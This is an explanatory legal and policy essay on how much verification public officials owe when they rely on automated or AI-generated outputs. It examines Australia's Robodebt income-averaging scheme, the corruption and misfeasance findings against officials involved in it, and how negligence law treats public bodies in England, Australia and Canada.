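# Reasonable verification when public officials rely on AI-generated advice

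## What officials rely on, and what the law can ask about it

Public officials in many countries now make decisions with the help of automated systems. A system's output is whatever it gives the official, such as the amount a benefits office has supposedly overpaid, a list of suspicious claims for a fraud team, a name for a detective to match a face on camera, or a draft report for a social worker. Some outputs are wrong, and people have lost money or their liberty because an official acted on one. Much of the legal argument afterwards is about how much verification the official or agency owed the person harmed. Verification means any step that tests an output against something other than the output itself.

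### How widely officials use AI

In the last quarter of 2025, Gallup found that 43% of public-sector employees in the United States used AI at least a few times a year, up from 17% in mid-2023 (Makridis, *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*). Daily users and those who used it several times a week made up 21% of employees. A survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries put the share using AI at over 70% (ITIF, *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI*, 2026). Google sponsored that survey, and the countries include heavy adopters such as Singapore and India, so the Gallup figure is the better guide to the United States.

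Officials mostly gain time from the tools. In Britain's 2025 survey of its civil service, 27% of respondents said that AI saved them at least an hour a week (Dunton, *People Survey 2025*, 2026). Verification takes up some of the time saved. Many users are also beginners. InnovateUS, which trains American public employees, found that 51% of those it trained had never used generative AI before its course, and 19% of the non-users did not know whether their employer allowed it (Blake, *51% of Public Workers New to AI, InnovateUS Reports*, 2026). People who sign up for training probably know less than their colleagues, so the share of beginners among all public employees may be lower.

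Governments also count their AI systems. New Zealand's Government Digital Delivery Agency found 545 uses at 59 public bodies in its *Cross-agency survey of use cases for artificial intelligence (AI)*, twice the previous count. Of these, 167 were in operation. The US federal inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 uses. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports growth of 105% from 2024, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports 69%, because they use different totals for 2024. Both percentages include changes in reporting as well as new use. NASA, for example, told FedScoop for *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that its entries rose from 18 to 425 mainly because it changed what it reported.

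The inventory also leaves out much everyday use. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), does not require agencies to list ordinary commercial software item by item unless the use is "high-impact". Yet more than three quarters of the large agencies had given a chatbot to at least 10,000 employees, an OMB official said, according to FedScoop.

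### Four kinds of output

How much an official can check depends on what the system has produced.

A rule-based calculation applies fixed rules to recorded facts, such as earnings, to work out an entitlement or a debt. It is the easiest output to verify because anyone with the same inputs and rule can repeat it, but repeating it tests only the arithmetic. In Robodebt, the Australian scheme that raised welfare debts from averaged income data, a second calculation by the same rule would have produced the same error. Somebody also has to compare the rule with the statute, and the inputs with the person's own records. In *Information Law and Automated Governance*, the UK Supreme Court justice Lord Sales (2023) describes a mundane input problem. A taxpayer entered a loss in the free-text space of a tax return instead of the official box. The tax authority argued that the return was inaccurate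 because a computer would read each box separately. The court disagreed, reasoning that a document in English keeps the same meaning when a machine reads it.

Statistical scores are harder to verify. A score estimates how likely something is from how other people behaved in the past. Durham police in England used a tool called HART, which took 34 pieces of data about a suspect and predicted whether that person would offend in the next two years. An official deciding the case has no fact to compare the prediction with yet, and the later outcome does not show whether one person's score was right either. If a tool gives a hundred people a 70% risk and seventy of them reoffend, it was right about the group even though thirty did not. An official can check the 34 inputs and ask for the tool's record over many cases, but cannot verify one person's score the way one can verify a sum. Being hard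 to verify does not make scores worse than human judgment; as Sales notes, research found HART more accurate than experienced officers.

A match against a database concerns a fact that already exists. Facial recognition software, for example, compares a face on camera with stored photographs, and the two images in a match either show the same person or do not. Looking at the pair again is a weak check, because the software selected them for looking alike. Corroboration, which is independent evidence for the same conclusion, has to come from elsewhere, such as a witness who knows the suspect, a phone record or a shift rota.

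A reader can check some claims in a generated document in a minute, by opening a cited source or comparing a date with the file. Other claims can hardly be checked at all, and misleading emphasis and omissions are also hard to detect. Reboot Democracy's *From Curiosity to Capability* describes an untrained child protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria who wrote a court report with ChatGPT's help and did not notice that the draft played down signs of danger. Checking the draft sentence by sentence may not expose a fault like that. The worker would have had to form a view of the family first and then compare the draft with it.

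### From the system to the person affected

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has used a machine-learning tool on requests for benefit advances. The model was trained on past fraud cases. It scored new requests and flagged the suspicious ones to caseworkers, who decided which cases to review first. The process behind a single flagged request has at least five points where a check could be made.

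Before the tool goes into service, the department can test how often it errs and for whom. South Wales Police skipped part of this step when it used facial recognition without trying to find out whether the software was racially biased. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal held that the force had breached its equality duty and did not accept the supplier's wish to keep its product confidential as an excuse. Once the tool is in use, somebody can check the claimant's data as it enters the system. When the tool flags a claim, the caseworker can look for evidence of fraud that does not come from the model. A letter giving reasons then lets the claimant, who often knows the facts best, check them. The final check is an appeal.

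Ng, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Revitalising Public Law in a Technological Era*, describe a similar chain, from data input through explanation to remedy, and argue that the later stages depend on the earlier ones. A claimant cannot dispute a score they never learn about. Late checks also shift the work onto the person affected, who bears the loss in the meantime. Winning an appeal months later does little for someone who needs an advance to pay this week's rent.

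Lawyers are reassured when a human is "in the loop", meaning that a person makes the decision and treats the output as one piece of information. A human is "over the loop" when the system decides and a person steps in where necessary, and "out of the loop" when people are hardly involved. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on there being a human in the loop when it upheld a prison sentence passed with the help of a secret risk-scoring algorithm, reasoning that the defendant could challenge the score and the judge had still exercised judgment. But a human's presence is little evidence that anyone verified the output, because reviewers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. Sales notes that at Sweden's student finance board the system in effect makes some loan-repayment decisions, and the law requires officers to sign them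 and take responsibility.

Since 2025, American federal policy has counted an AI use as high-impact, and required testing and monitoring, only if its output is "the principal basis" for a decision. The earlier test covered tools that "control or significantly influence" outcomes. Brookings found 445 high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory and 32 that agencies had downgraded, including some tools for sorting threats at FBI field offices. For more than half of the downgrades, the agency's reason was that the output was not the principal basis. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the earlier policy, told FedScoop that this line is very hard to draw, and that asking whether a tool is part of the decision process at all would be much easier. Friedler seems right, because if a caseworker opens only flagged files, the flag determines who faces an investigation, whatever the eventual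 decision is based on. Even among deployed uses labeled high-impact, more than 85% lack some of the required information about safeguards.

### Lawfulness, care and payment

When a wrong output has done harm, three legal questions arise, and people often run them together.

One legal question is whether the decision was lawful. In judicial review, a court examines whether a public official had the power to make a decision and used that power properly, not whether the decision was wrong. A decision can be unlawful even if nobody was careless. In a 2017 British case, *Khan Properties*, a tax computer had issued a £100 penalty for a late return. The tribunal held that a computer could not make that decision because the statute required an officer to make it. Parliament later changed the law.

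Whether somebody failed to take care is a separate question from whether they acted lawfully. An agency can act unlawfully even after careful thought, because a court later reads the statute differently. Negligence is the failure to take the care that a reasonable person or body would take, and it applies only where the law imposes a duty to take care.

A claimant may prove carelessness and still receive no compensation because a statute or doctrine protects the defendant. When the bank BCCI collapsed in 1991, depositors who lost money sought compensation from its supervisor, the Bank of England. The Banking Act 1987 made the Bank immune unless it had acted in bad faith, and both sides accepted that a negligence claim was impossible. The depositors therefore sued for misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong that an official commits by knowingly or recklessly exceeding lawful power and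 causing harm. In *Three Rivers District Council v. Bank of England* (2001), the House of Lords allowed the claim to go to trial, and Lord Hope, one of the judges, agreed that the immunity largely explained why the depositors had taken on the heavier burden of proving misfeasance. Immunities generally do not make an act any less careless, but they require the victim to prove something worse than carelessness.

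It also matters whom the claimant sues. An individual official answers for what that person did and knew. The agency may answer for its staff and for its own choices, such as buying an untested tool or setting targets that leave no time to read files. The state pays what the agency owes and sometimes has immunities of its own. The supplier is another possible defendant. According to Brookings, contractors helped build 72% of the fully deployed federal AI uses for which agencies disclosed an origin. A supplier may be the only party that knows the error rate, and Sales doubts that contractors will readily share such information or that public bodies will understand it when they do. A manager may know about the complaints, while the caseworker may know only the file. A claimant who must prove one person's guilty knowledge could therefore find that no one knew all the relevant facts.

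### The ladder of fault

In *Borden v. United States* (2021), a criminal case, the US Supreme Court listed four states of mind in descending order of blame: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Civil claims against officials use much the same ranking, with honest mistake below negligence.

Suppose a benefits office's system calculates that a claimant received £1,900 too much. A caseworker signs the demand. In fact the claimant owes nothing.

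If the employer had reported the wrong wages everywhere, every record the caseworker compared would have agreed with the output. The demand would then be an honest mistake, and nobody in the office would be at fault. In a second case, the file contains correct payslips, but the caseworker does not open them and never considers that the figure might be wrong. This is negligence if a reasonable caseworker would have looked. In SCOTUSblog's summary of *Borden*, a negligent person should have been aware of a serious risk but was not. Criminal law also requires the lapse to be gross, while an ordinary civil claim requires only a failure of reasonable care.

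Next, suppose that a manager had warned staff the week before that the system counts wages twice for people who change jobs, as this claimant did. The caseworker remembers the warning, thinks the figure may well be wrong, and signs anyway because the monthly target is due. That is recklessness, which means going ahead while aware of a serious risk. A caseworker who checks the payslips, sees that there is no debt and still signs acts with knowledge. The Model Penal Code, an influential American model statute, defines knowledge as awareness that a result is "practically certain to follow" (quoted in The ALI Adviser's *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Model Penal Code*). The most culpable caseworker signs to punish the claimant for an earlier complaint. English lawyers call this targeted malice, and Litigation Letter's *Misfeasance in Public Office* lists it as one of the two forms of the tort, along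 with knowingly acting without power.

The negligent caseworker and the reckless one both left the same payslips unread, and they differ only in that the reckless one remembered the warning. This is why emails and meeting notes matter in these cases. The House of Lords required actual awareness of a serious risk for misfeasance, which awkwardly makes an official who never reads warnings safer from that claim than one who reads them and hesitates. The official must also lack an honest belief that the act is lawful, so a caseworker who doubts the figure but sincerely thinks the rules allow a demand until the claimant disproves it may escape liability for misfeasance.

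### Judging by what was known at the time

Courts judge reasonable care by what the official knew or could have found out when acting, and by the time and means available. Hindsight distorts both. After the harm, a court looks at one file and already knows that the payslips matter. On the day, the caseworker may have had forty files that all looked alike, nearly all of them correct. A duty to open the payslips in this file would have applied to every file that looked the same, so the court has to ask whether it would have been reasonable to expect the caseworker to check them all.

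The standard changes as officials learn more. Signing advice without checking it might be defensible at first but careless once complaints have come in. In the BCCI case, the judges divided the bank's history into four periods, and Lord Steyn gave most weight to the months from April 1990, when the Bank of England knew that BCCI would soon collapse unless it was rescued. Lord Hope left it to the trial judge to decide, as a question of degree, whether the risk at a given date was serious enough to make inaction reckless.

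Judicial review has a similar rule. As Sales explains, the court normally starts from the material the decision-maker had at the time. But the decision-maker must also have taken reasonable steps to obtain the relevant information, so an official gains no advantage by failing to look for it.

An agency's promises also affect what counts as reasonable verification. Australia's Department of Social Services committed in early 2026 to having a human check every AI output before anyone acts on it, according to APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services*. Ng and colleagues name it as the department behind Robodebt. A caseworker there who forwards an output unread will find it harder to argue that a reasonable colleague would have done the same.

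## Robodebt: unlawful debts and the search for individual fault

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used Robodebt to claim money from hundreds of thousands of people, although anyone who had done casual work could have spotted the flaw in its calculation. A class action, a royal commission and an anti-corruption investigation have since looked for officials who knew that the debts were unlawful, but they mostly found people who had relied on one another.

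### How averaging produces a false debt

People on Australian benefits report their earnings for each fortnight, and their payments depend on those earnings. The tax office records the total that employers paid each person over the year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, compared the two. The department spread the annual total evenly over the year's fortnights and checked the average against the earnings reported for each one. Where the average was higher, it inferred that the person had under-reported and invited them to show otherwise. If they did not, it demanded repayment.

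Suppose someone earns $1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses the job, and spends the next 13 on benefits with no income. They report all of this correctly. The tax record shows $13,000 for the year, and dividing by 26 gives $500 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing. Under a simplified benefit rule that withdraws 50 cents for each dollar of income above $100 a fortnight, an income of $500 would reduce the benefit by half of $400, or $200. Over 13 fortnights on benefits, the person would appear to have been overpaid 13 × $200 = $2,600, even though they owe nothing.

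Averaging understates this person's income by $500 in each working fortnight, but this does not reduce the false debt because they received no benefit in those fortnights. Someone who earned $500 every fortnight, claimed benefits for 13 of them and hid the earnings would have the same $13,000 on the tax record but would truly owe $2,600. Telling the two cases apart requires a payslip, a bank statement or a call to the employer, because only those show when the money came in.

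### The checks the scheme removed

Human Services had matched its records with tax data for years before Robodebt. A mismatch used to go to a compliance officer, who would usually contact the person and look for evidence from others, such as employers. Officers averaged the income in the tax data only as a last resort, if they had searched everywhere and still could not work out the person's fortnightly income. Robodebt dropped this search, and when a person did not respond, the department went straight to the average.

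The reason was the volume of cases. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the department could investigate fewer than 30,000 cases a year by hand, while the proposal to Cabinet was for about 867,000 interventions over three years. Its projected savings of $1.2 billion depended on averaging the income of people who did not reply, and 60% did not reply in the 2015 pilot. Recipients who did not reply might have moved house or not kept their payslips, but the department treated their silence much like evidence of a debt.

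Staff ran the pilot by hand because the software was not ready, and they applied the same default averaging to people who had not responded. Having a person "in the loop" made no difference, since the staff were carrying out the rule and nobody had asked them to test it.

The older process was also less careful than it looks beside Robodebt. Services Australia, the successor to Human Services, later sampled cases from 2003 to 2020 and found 1,117 income updates that had led to a debt or to a tribunal decision about a debt. Staff had relied on apportionment, a method similar to averaging, in 714 of them. In 457 of those, the file already held enough evidence for a proper calculation. The sample includes the Robodebt years, so it does not give an error rate for the older process alone. Still, it suggests that officers often did not use evidence they already had.

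The change reversed the burden of proof for recipients. An agency that claims a debt normally has to prove it, but under Robodebt recipients had to disprove an inference about their fortnightly income as far back as the 2010–11 tax year, often with records that only a former employer still had. Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse in Melbourne, told AAP that the benefits agency took $11,500 from her bank account without warning in 2017, although she had agreed to a payment plan, and that she could not then afford medical care for her daughter. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026), which carries her account, puts the total recovered at more than $750 million from almost 400,000 people, a little under $2,000 each, and notes that the scheme was linked to a number of suicides. The government had claimed much more than it recovered. The Federal Court's 2021 judgment on the class action put the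 unlawful claims at about $1.76 billion, against some 433,000 people.

These debts could be unlawful without being false. Some recipients had been overpaid, and a proper calculation might have shown that they owed something. The demand was still unlawful, because averaging their income could not establish the debt.

### What officials were told, and when

The Department of Human Services devised and ran the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for benefits policy and for deciding whether a proposal complied with the law. Late in 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at Social Services advised that using averaged income to work out entitlements might not be consistent with the legislation.

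Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, received the proposal in a February 2015 briefing that included Social Services' view that the law would have to change. He authorised the departments to develop the idea together. On 26 February Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, gave her counterpart at Human Services, Malisa Golightly, what she called her bottom line, which was that the government could not change how it calculated income without legislation. The next day Mark Withnell, who ran the business integrity division under Golightly, wrongly told two Social Services officials that a revised proposal would not use averaging. Withnell had the wording altered so that the submission no longer mentioned averaging and stated that the way of assessing income would not change. An attached checklist recorded that no legislation was needed. Cabinet's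 Expenditure Review Committee approved the submission on 25 March.

By the end of 2016 the press was reporting on many people with debts they did not recognise, and academics and lawyers were questioning whether the scheme was legal. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry in January 2017. Inside Human Services, Golightly asked the lawyers for something quickly, doubted that the department needed formal outside advice yet, and wrote that she did not want to "scare the horses". The chief counsel, Annette Musolino, replied that nobody had ever advised on the legality of the whole process and that the department could consider getting such advice, but it did not get any for more than two years.

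In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the scheme was operating consistently with the law, which gave officials a reason to stop questioning its legality. In a draft appendix to that report, the Ombudsman's legal team had worked out exactly how the averaging operated and determined that no statute authorised it. The appendix was removed before publication, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission records the removal as unexplained. Of all the checks on Robodebt, this one came closest to working, because people outside both departments had tested the rule against the statute and got the right answer.

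In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, decided a case against the department. By May an internal summary recorded that there were no grounds to appeal. The barrister Peter Hanks set out the legal objections at a conference in July. Musolino told the head of the department that none of the criticisms were new. This was accurate, but it could also have been a reason to worry.

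Court cases ended the scheme. In 2019 Victoria Legal Aid, a public legal service, brought Federal Court challenges for two recipients, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato. The department dropped Masterton's debt before the court could rule on it. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that aspects of averaging did not comply with the legislation. In November the Commonwealth consented to orders declaring the demand on Amato invalid, because averaged income could not satisfy a decision-maker that she owed the money. The government then stopped raising debts based only on averaged income, and later cancelled the existing ones and promised refunds.

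In August 2022, a new government set up the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes. The commission reported that it heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents from the Commonwealth. Its July 2023 report found the scheme flawed from the outset and called it "neither fair nor legal". Prime Minister Albanese repeated those words that day in his statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Holmes put the referrals of individuals in a separate sealed chapter.

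### Misfeasance in public office

Amato did not have to show that anybody had behaved badly, but a recipient who wants damages for misfeasance in public office does. The House of Lords set out the English version of this tort in the BCCI litigation, and the leading Australian case is *Northern Territory v Mengel* (1995). Stock inspectors had told a family of cattle farmers that they could not move their herd because of suspected disease. The inspectors had no legal power to impose the restriction, and the family lost money. The High Court rejected the misfeasance claim because the inspectors had not known they lacked the power.

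As in England, the officer must have intended harm, known that the act was beyond their power and likely to cause harm, or been recklessly indifferent to both. The court in *Mengel* refused to extend the tort to officers who merely ought to have known. It also observed that liability is ordinarily personal, so a claimant who wants the state to pay may have to show that the officer acted with some form of authority from the state.

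Robodebt recipients could prove the unlawful act and, in many cases, the loss. Knowledge was much harder to prove because it was divided among different people. The staff who sent the letters had probably never seen the 2014 advice. Some of the officials who had seen it were not running the scheme, and those who were running it had persuaded themselves that the advice did not apply. They argued that the department had always averaged as a last resort, and that it had no other option when a person did not reply. This argument was poor because the department had not looked anywhere else first. But an official who sincerely believes a bad legal argument has a defence to misfeasance, unless the official also saw a serious risk that it was wrong and did not care.

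### The class action

Recipients began a class action against the Commonwealth in late 2019, seeking refunds and damages for negligence. The negligence claim raised the unresolved question of whether the Commonwealth owed them a duty of care. The parties settled before trial. The Commonwealth agreed to pay $112 million on top of the refunds, without admitting liability, and Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved the settlement in June 2021.

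Murphy called Robodebt a "massive failure of public administration" in a judgment that the National Anti-Corruption Commission quotes at length. Murphy wrote that it should have been obvious to ministers and senior public servants that many people on benefits have irregular earnings and that an average would misstate them. Proving that anyone knew the scheme was unlawful was "quite another thing", Murphy wrote, and little in the material before the court came close to doing so. Murphy added that a stuff-up is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy.

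In Murphy's view, based on the documents available in 2021, the officials fell well short of reasonable care, but the claimants lacked the evidence for anything worse. The royal commission later questioned the officials at length and obtained internal emails and legal drafts on a scale that private litigants rarely can. The class action's lawyers then appealed against the approval of the settlement, arguing that the new evidence supported a claim of misfeasance. In September 2025 the Commonwealth agreed to pay a further $475 million plus costs, subject to the court's approval.

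The second payment was more than four times the first, and the main change between them was the evidence about what officials knew. The increase fairly indicates how much proof of knowledge is worth in negotiation. It is weaker evidence that anybody committed misfeasance, because governments also settle to avoid the cost and embarrassment of a trial, and this government had called the scheme illegal and cruel. No court has decided whether a Robodebt official committed the tort.

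### The corruption findings of March 2026

The sealed chapter referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, a new federal body that investigates serious or systemic corruption. In 2024 the Commission announced that it would take no action, since a second inquiry would add little. Robertson, in *Report to the Inspector of National Anti-Corruption Commission*, found that the Commission's head had declared a conflict of interest over one of the six, whom he knew well, but still spoke at length at the meeting that considered the referrals. The Inspector, who oversees the Commission, concluded that this was officer misconduct. Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, then reconsidered the decision, and an investigation began in April 2025 under a deputy commissioner, Kylie Kilgour.

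Kilgour had to decide on the balance of probabilities whether each person had engaged in corrupt conduct. The statute covers breaches of public trust and conduct that harms the honest or impartial performance of public duties. Kilgour read it to mean that conduct that merely makes the performance worse is not enough, so an official who does the job badly but honestly is not corrupt, regardless of how much damage results.

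Two officials met the test. Kilgour found that Withnell had known throughout that automatic averaging was the core of the scheme, and had deliberately misled Social Services by denying it. Withnell gave the royal commission one version of events and Kilgour another, and his lawyers then offered a third. The only motive Kilgour found was exhaustion. Witnesses described Golightly as a frightening manager who bullied subordinates and would not hear bad news, and Kilgour thought it most likely that Withnell had given up insisting on integrity "in favour of a quieter life". Golightly died in 2021, before either inquiry could question her.

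But Kilgour was not satisfied that Withnell had meant to mislead Cabinet. By late February 2015, two of Withnell's subordinates, Scott Britton and Jason Ryman, may have convinced him that averaging for people who did not reply was lawful. Britton and Ryman honestly believed it was. None of the senior people in that part of Human Services properly understood the provisions that required fortnightly assessment. They relied on a departmental guide or, more often, on their sense of what the department had always done. Their belief was honest because they did not understand the law, but that ignorance was a serious failing in people designing a billion-dollar debt program.

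In Wilson's case, which concerned the Ombudsman's inquiry, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that she had left the 2014 legal advice out of a response in February 2017. It also found that a week later she made three statements to the Ombudsman that she knew were misleading. She said that Human Services had adjusted its use of averaging after Social Services raised concerns, that Social Services had therefore stopped asking for legislation, and that the 2014 advice had concerned a different proposal. Kilgour did not count Wilson's silence at an earlier meeting as deceit, since that meeting only settled the scope of the inquiry and Wilson had just asked for new legal advice because she was unsure.

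Neither case went to prosecutors. Kilgour could compel witnesses to answer, but a criminal court cannot use those answers against them. Without their admissions, a jury could reasonably doubt what either of them had intended.

The other four had all failed to ask a question or notice a problem, and Kilgour accepted that each had an honest explanation. Catherine Halbert, who helped settle the answer to the Ombudsman, had joined the matter late and pieced together its history from emails that suggested Social Services had changed its position. She had no reason to protect other people's decisions. Musolino had assured a new head of Human Services in 2018 that the scheme was lawful, citing a long-standing principle that officials may rely on the best evidence available. No such principle exists, but Musolino had been told it did and believed it.

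Kathryn Campbell ran Human Services, which had about 34,000 staff, in 2015. She knew from the February briefing that Social Services wanted legislation, but did not notice that the final submission said none was needed. She was concentrating on costs across 58 budget measures and assumed that Social Services had dealt with the law. The royal commission thought this an extraordinary oversight for someone so senior. Kilgour disagreed, partly because Finn Pratt, the head of Social Services, had missed the same thing and nobody accused him of dishonesty. That comparison is a fairly good argument that Campbell was honest, but it does not show that her oversight was reasonable, since both department heads could have been careless.

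Campbell was also alleged to have stopped the consultants PwC from delivering a report on the scheme's problems. PwC had finished a 106-page draft, in which it said the department needed to redesign how it was implementing the scheme. The department paid the final invoice of about $470,000 but never received the report. Kilgour found it more likely that Golightly had decided, without Campbell, to stop the report.

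### A minister's reliance on advice

Morrison's case is the closest these inquiries came to the question of reasonable verification, and the royal commission and Kilgour answered it differently. Morrison had read in February that the scheme needed legislation, but the submission he took to Cabinet in March said it did not and gave no reason for the change. The royal commission concluded that he was not entitled to rely on the submission "without further question". The Cabinet Handbook makes ministers responsible for the accuracy of what they bring to Cabinet, and the obvious step was to ask his own department why it had changed its position.

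Kilgour distinguished a minister's responsibility to Cabinet, which does not depend on personal fault, from the personal duty to be honest. She also rejected the claim that Morrison should have realised the submission was misleading. Departments often disagree early and settle their differences later, so a changed position was not suspicious in itself. The February briefing only authorised further work, whereas the submission was the departments' final advice, and ministers treated it as a warranty from both department heads that they had dealt with every issue. Morrison was not a lawyer, and other departments, including Finance, had reviewed the proposal and raised no problem. The proposal was one of 51 in the portfolio's budget submission, and the committee was meeting for four to six hours at a time over several weeks. Its members worked from Finance's summaries and rarely opened the attachments.

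Most of this persuasively explains why Morrison did not ask. A minister who reopened every technical question would get very little done, and having specialists sign off on a proposal is a form of verification, but only if the person signing has checked it. Morrison relied on the heads of the departments. Campbell relied on Golightly and on Social Services, and Wilson relied on what Human Services told her. A few officials at the bottom of the chain relied on past practice. Each signature made the next person more confident but added no evidence that the scheme was lawful.

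Kilgour also argued that asking would have achieved nothing, because Pratt would have consulted Wilson, Wilson would have consulted a subordinate, and the reply would have been that Social Services now better understood how the scheme complied. That may be right, but on Kilgour's own findings, Wilson still believed in March 2015 that the scheme did not use averaging, while Finance officials must have understood that its savings depended on it. If Wilson had answered the minister from her own knowledge, she would have contradicted the costings. A first question might have produced only reassurance, but a follow-up about where the savings would come from had a decent chance of exposing the problem.

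Morrison, as quoted in AAP's *Grossly disappointing robodebt victim’s despair*, took the outcome to confirm that ministers must be able to rely on their departments' advice, "especially on matters of technical expertise". Kilgour's reasoning supports a narrower claim because it concerns final advice that two departments had formally approved and other departments had reviewed, given to a minister who had no particular reason to be suspicious. An official who receives an unsigned calculation from a computer has few of those assurances.

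### What the sealed chapter adds

Gallagher, Rowland and Plibersek explain in *Statement on the NACC’s Operation Myrtleford report* that Holmes had asked for the chapter to stay sealed so that it would not prejudice later proceedings. The government released it in March 2026, the day after Kilgour's report came out. Beyond the six names, the chapter shows how serious the royal commission thought the failures to ask were. The published volumes had already criticised Morrison for not inquiring. The sealed chapter raised the possibility that he had "dishonestly refrained from making an obvious inquiry". It accused Musolino of dishonestly holding back advice because she expected her superiors not to want it, and Campbell of stopping work on a request for legal advice to keep the illegality from the Ombudsman.

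These allegations treat a failure to check as a form of deceit. It is an old idea in law that somebody who suspects the truth and avoids confirming it is in much the same moral position as somebody who knows it. Applying that idea here would also remove some of the advantage that officials gain by not reading warnings. But this kind of deceit is hard to prove, because the files don't show whether an official avoided a question or never thought of it. The royal commission inferred suspicion from the person's seniority and what they had read earlier. Kilgour wanted evidence that the person had actually been suspicious, and did not find enough in these cases.

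### Deception and the failure to check

The corruption findings on Robodebt reached officials who lied and not those who failed to check, because the statute Kilgour worked under covers only honesty and impartiality. The findings do not show that Australian law as a whole let off the officials who failed to check, since someone found not corrupt may still have been careless. The National Anti-Corruption Commission agreed with many of the criticisms of "serious maladministration" but said that such maladministration is often not corruption.

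Other parts of the law did address the missing check. In Amato's case, the demand was invalid because the department had no evidence that could establish a debt, whatever anyone had believed. The refunds followed from that illegality too. Officials can also be disciplined, because their code of conduct requires care and diligence as well as honesty. Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in robodebt rollout* reports that the royal commission's referrals led to inquiries into 16 people by the Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees standards in the federal bureaucracy. In 2024 the Public Service Commission found that 12 of the 16 had breached the code, including Campbell, whom Kilgour later cleared of corruption. Those who had already left the public service faced no penalty beyond the finding.

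Liability for damages has not extended to carelessness, at least so far. The negligence claim never went to judgment. The misfeasance claim, which might have covered officials who saw the risk and carried on, ended in a settlement paid from public funds. The legal consequences of deception were not especially severe either, since neither Withnell nor Wilson faced a charge.

Withnell's lie did not make the scheme unlawful. By the time Cabinet approved it, the two officials he had lied to knew that averaging was still part of the plan, but they had come to believe it was legal and let the proposal through. If Withnell had told them the truth in February, the same bad argument might well have prevailed in March. Kilgour thought that competent independent legal advice before the Cabinet meeting would very likely have stopped the scheme in the form it took. Nobody asked for that advice, and Kilgour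 found that most of the people who could have asked believed in good faith that someone else was dealing with the legal question.

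## Negligence: when a public body must check, and who pays

The Robodebt class action settled before any court decided whether the Commonwealth had owed recipients a duty of care. In most common-law countries, a person harmed by an unchecked output must prove that the public body owed them such a duty and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. They must meet the ordinary civil standard of proof, which Lawfare puts at more than 50% likely. People who sue over benefits or debts often lose because they fail to establish a duty, before the court hears anything about what the caseworker read.

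### Duty, policy and operation

Public bodies have no general exemption from negligence law. A council whose van hits a cyclist is liable as any employer would be. Negligence law is harder to apply to powers that only governments hold. CLIC's *Public authorities*, a legal guide for Hong Kong, uses ambulances as an example. A complaint that too few were on the road is about policy, and judges are reluctant to second-guess how a government divides its money. If the complaint is instead that an available crew was slow to answer a call, it concerns operation, meaning how a policy is carried out, and the ordinary rules may apply.

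The best-known English case on the distinction is *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970). Three officers took a group of young offenders to an island. The officers went to bed, and the boys damaged a yacht while escaping. The Home Office argued that light supervision was part of its policy of teaching the boys responsibility. The House of Lords did not interfere with the policy, but held that the officers could owe the yacht's owners a duty of care in carrying it out.

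An operational mistake may still not give rise to a negligence claim if a statute already provides a remedy. In *Jones v Department of Employment*, decided in the late 1980s, an official wrongly refused a man unemployment benefit. The man won his appeal and then sued for negligence. The Court of Appeal held that the official owed him no duty, largely because Parliament had given claimants a right of appeal. Judges also worry that damages claims would reopen decisions in the wrong court and make officials defensive. But a successful appeal only restores the benefit, and does not compensate a claimant who was evicted while waiting for it.

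Courts are also wary of claims for purely financial loss, meaning loss that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property. A car crash hurts the people nearby, but one person's lost income can leave a landlord unpaid, and then the landlord's bank, with no obvious limit. That worry is weak where an agency wrongly tells a named person that they owe a stated amount, but the general rule against recovering purely financial loss is still an obstacle for the claimant.

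### Four countries compared

English courts now rely less on the distinction between policy and operational decisions. In *Robinson* (2018), police officers knocked over an elderly passer-by while arresting a suspected drug dealer, and the Supreme Court held that they owed her a duty of care. The court distinguished making someone worse off, which can be negligent, from failing to protect them, which usually cannot. Demanding payment of a debt that does not exist makes the recipient worse off, but a claimant would still have to overcome *Jones* and the rule on financial loss.

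Australian courts weigh several factors, including the defendant's control, the claimant's vulnerability, and whether a duty would fit the statute. Some of these factors favour people on benefits. In *Perre v Apand* (1999), potato growers recovered purely financial losses from a company that had supplied diseased seed to a neighbour, partly because the company knew who was at risk and the growers could not protect themselves. But in *Sullivan v Moody* (2001), the High Court refused to impose a duty to fathers whom child protection staff had wrongly suspected of abuse, because it would conflict with the staff's duty to the children. A benefits agency could argue that a duty to the people it investigates would conflict with its duty to protect public money. That conflict seems weaker, since the agency gains nothing lawful from a false debt.

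Canada is the most open of the four to negligence claims against public bodies. Its Supreme Court gives immunity only to "core policy" decisions. In *Nelson v Marchi* (2021), a city had cleared snow from parking spaces into a continuous bank, and a woman injured her leg crossing it. The court asked how senior the decision-makers were, how they had reached the decision, how far it concerned budgets, and whether it rested on objective criteria. The city had no immunity because nobody had weighed up whether to leave a path through the snow. Canada also lets a suspect sue the police for a careless investigation, which English law generally does not. Canadian courts disagree about whether tax officials owe taxpayers a duty of care. A British Columbia judge found in 2014 that auditors owed a taxpayer this duty, but Alberta's Court of Appeal refused to recognise one in 2017.

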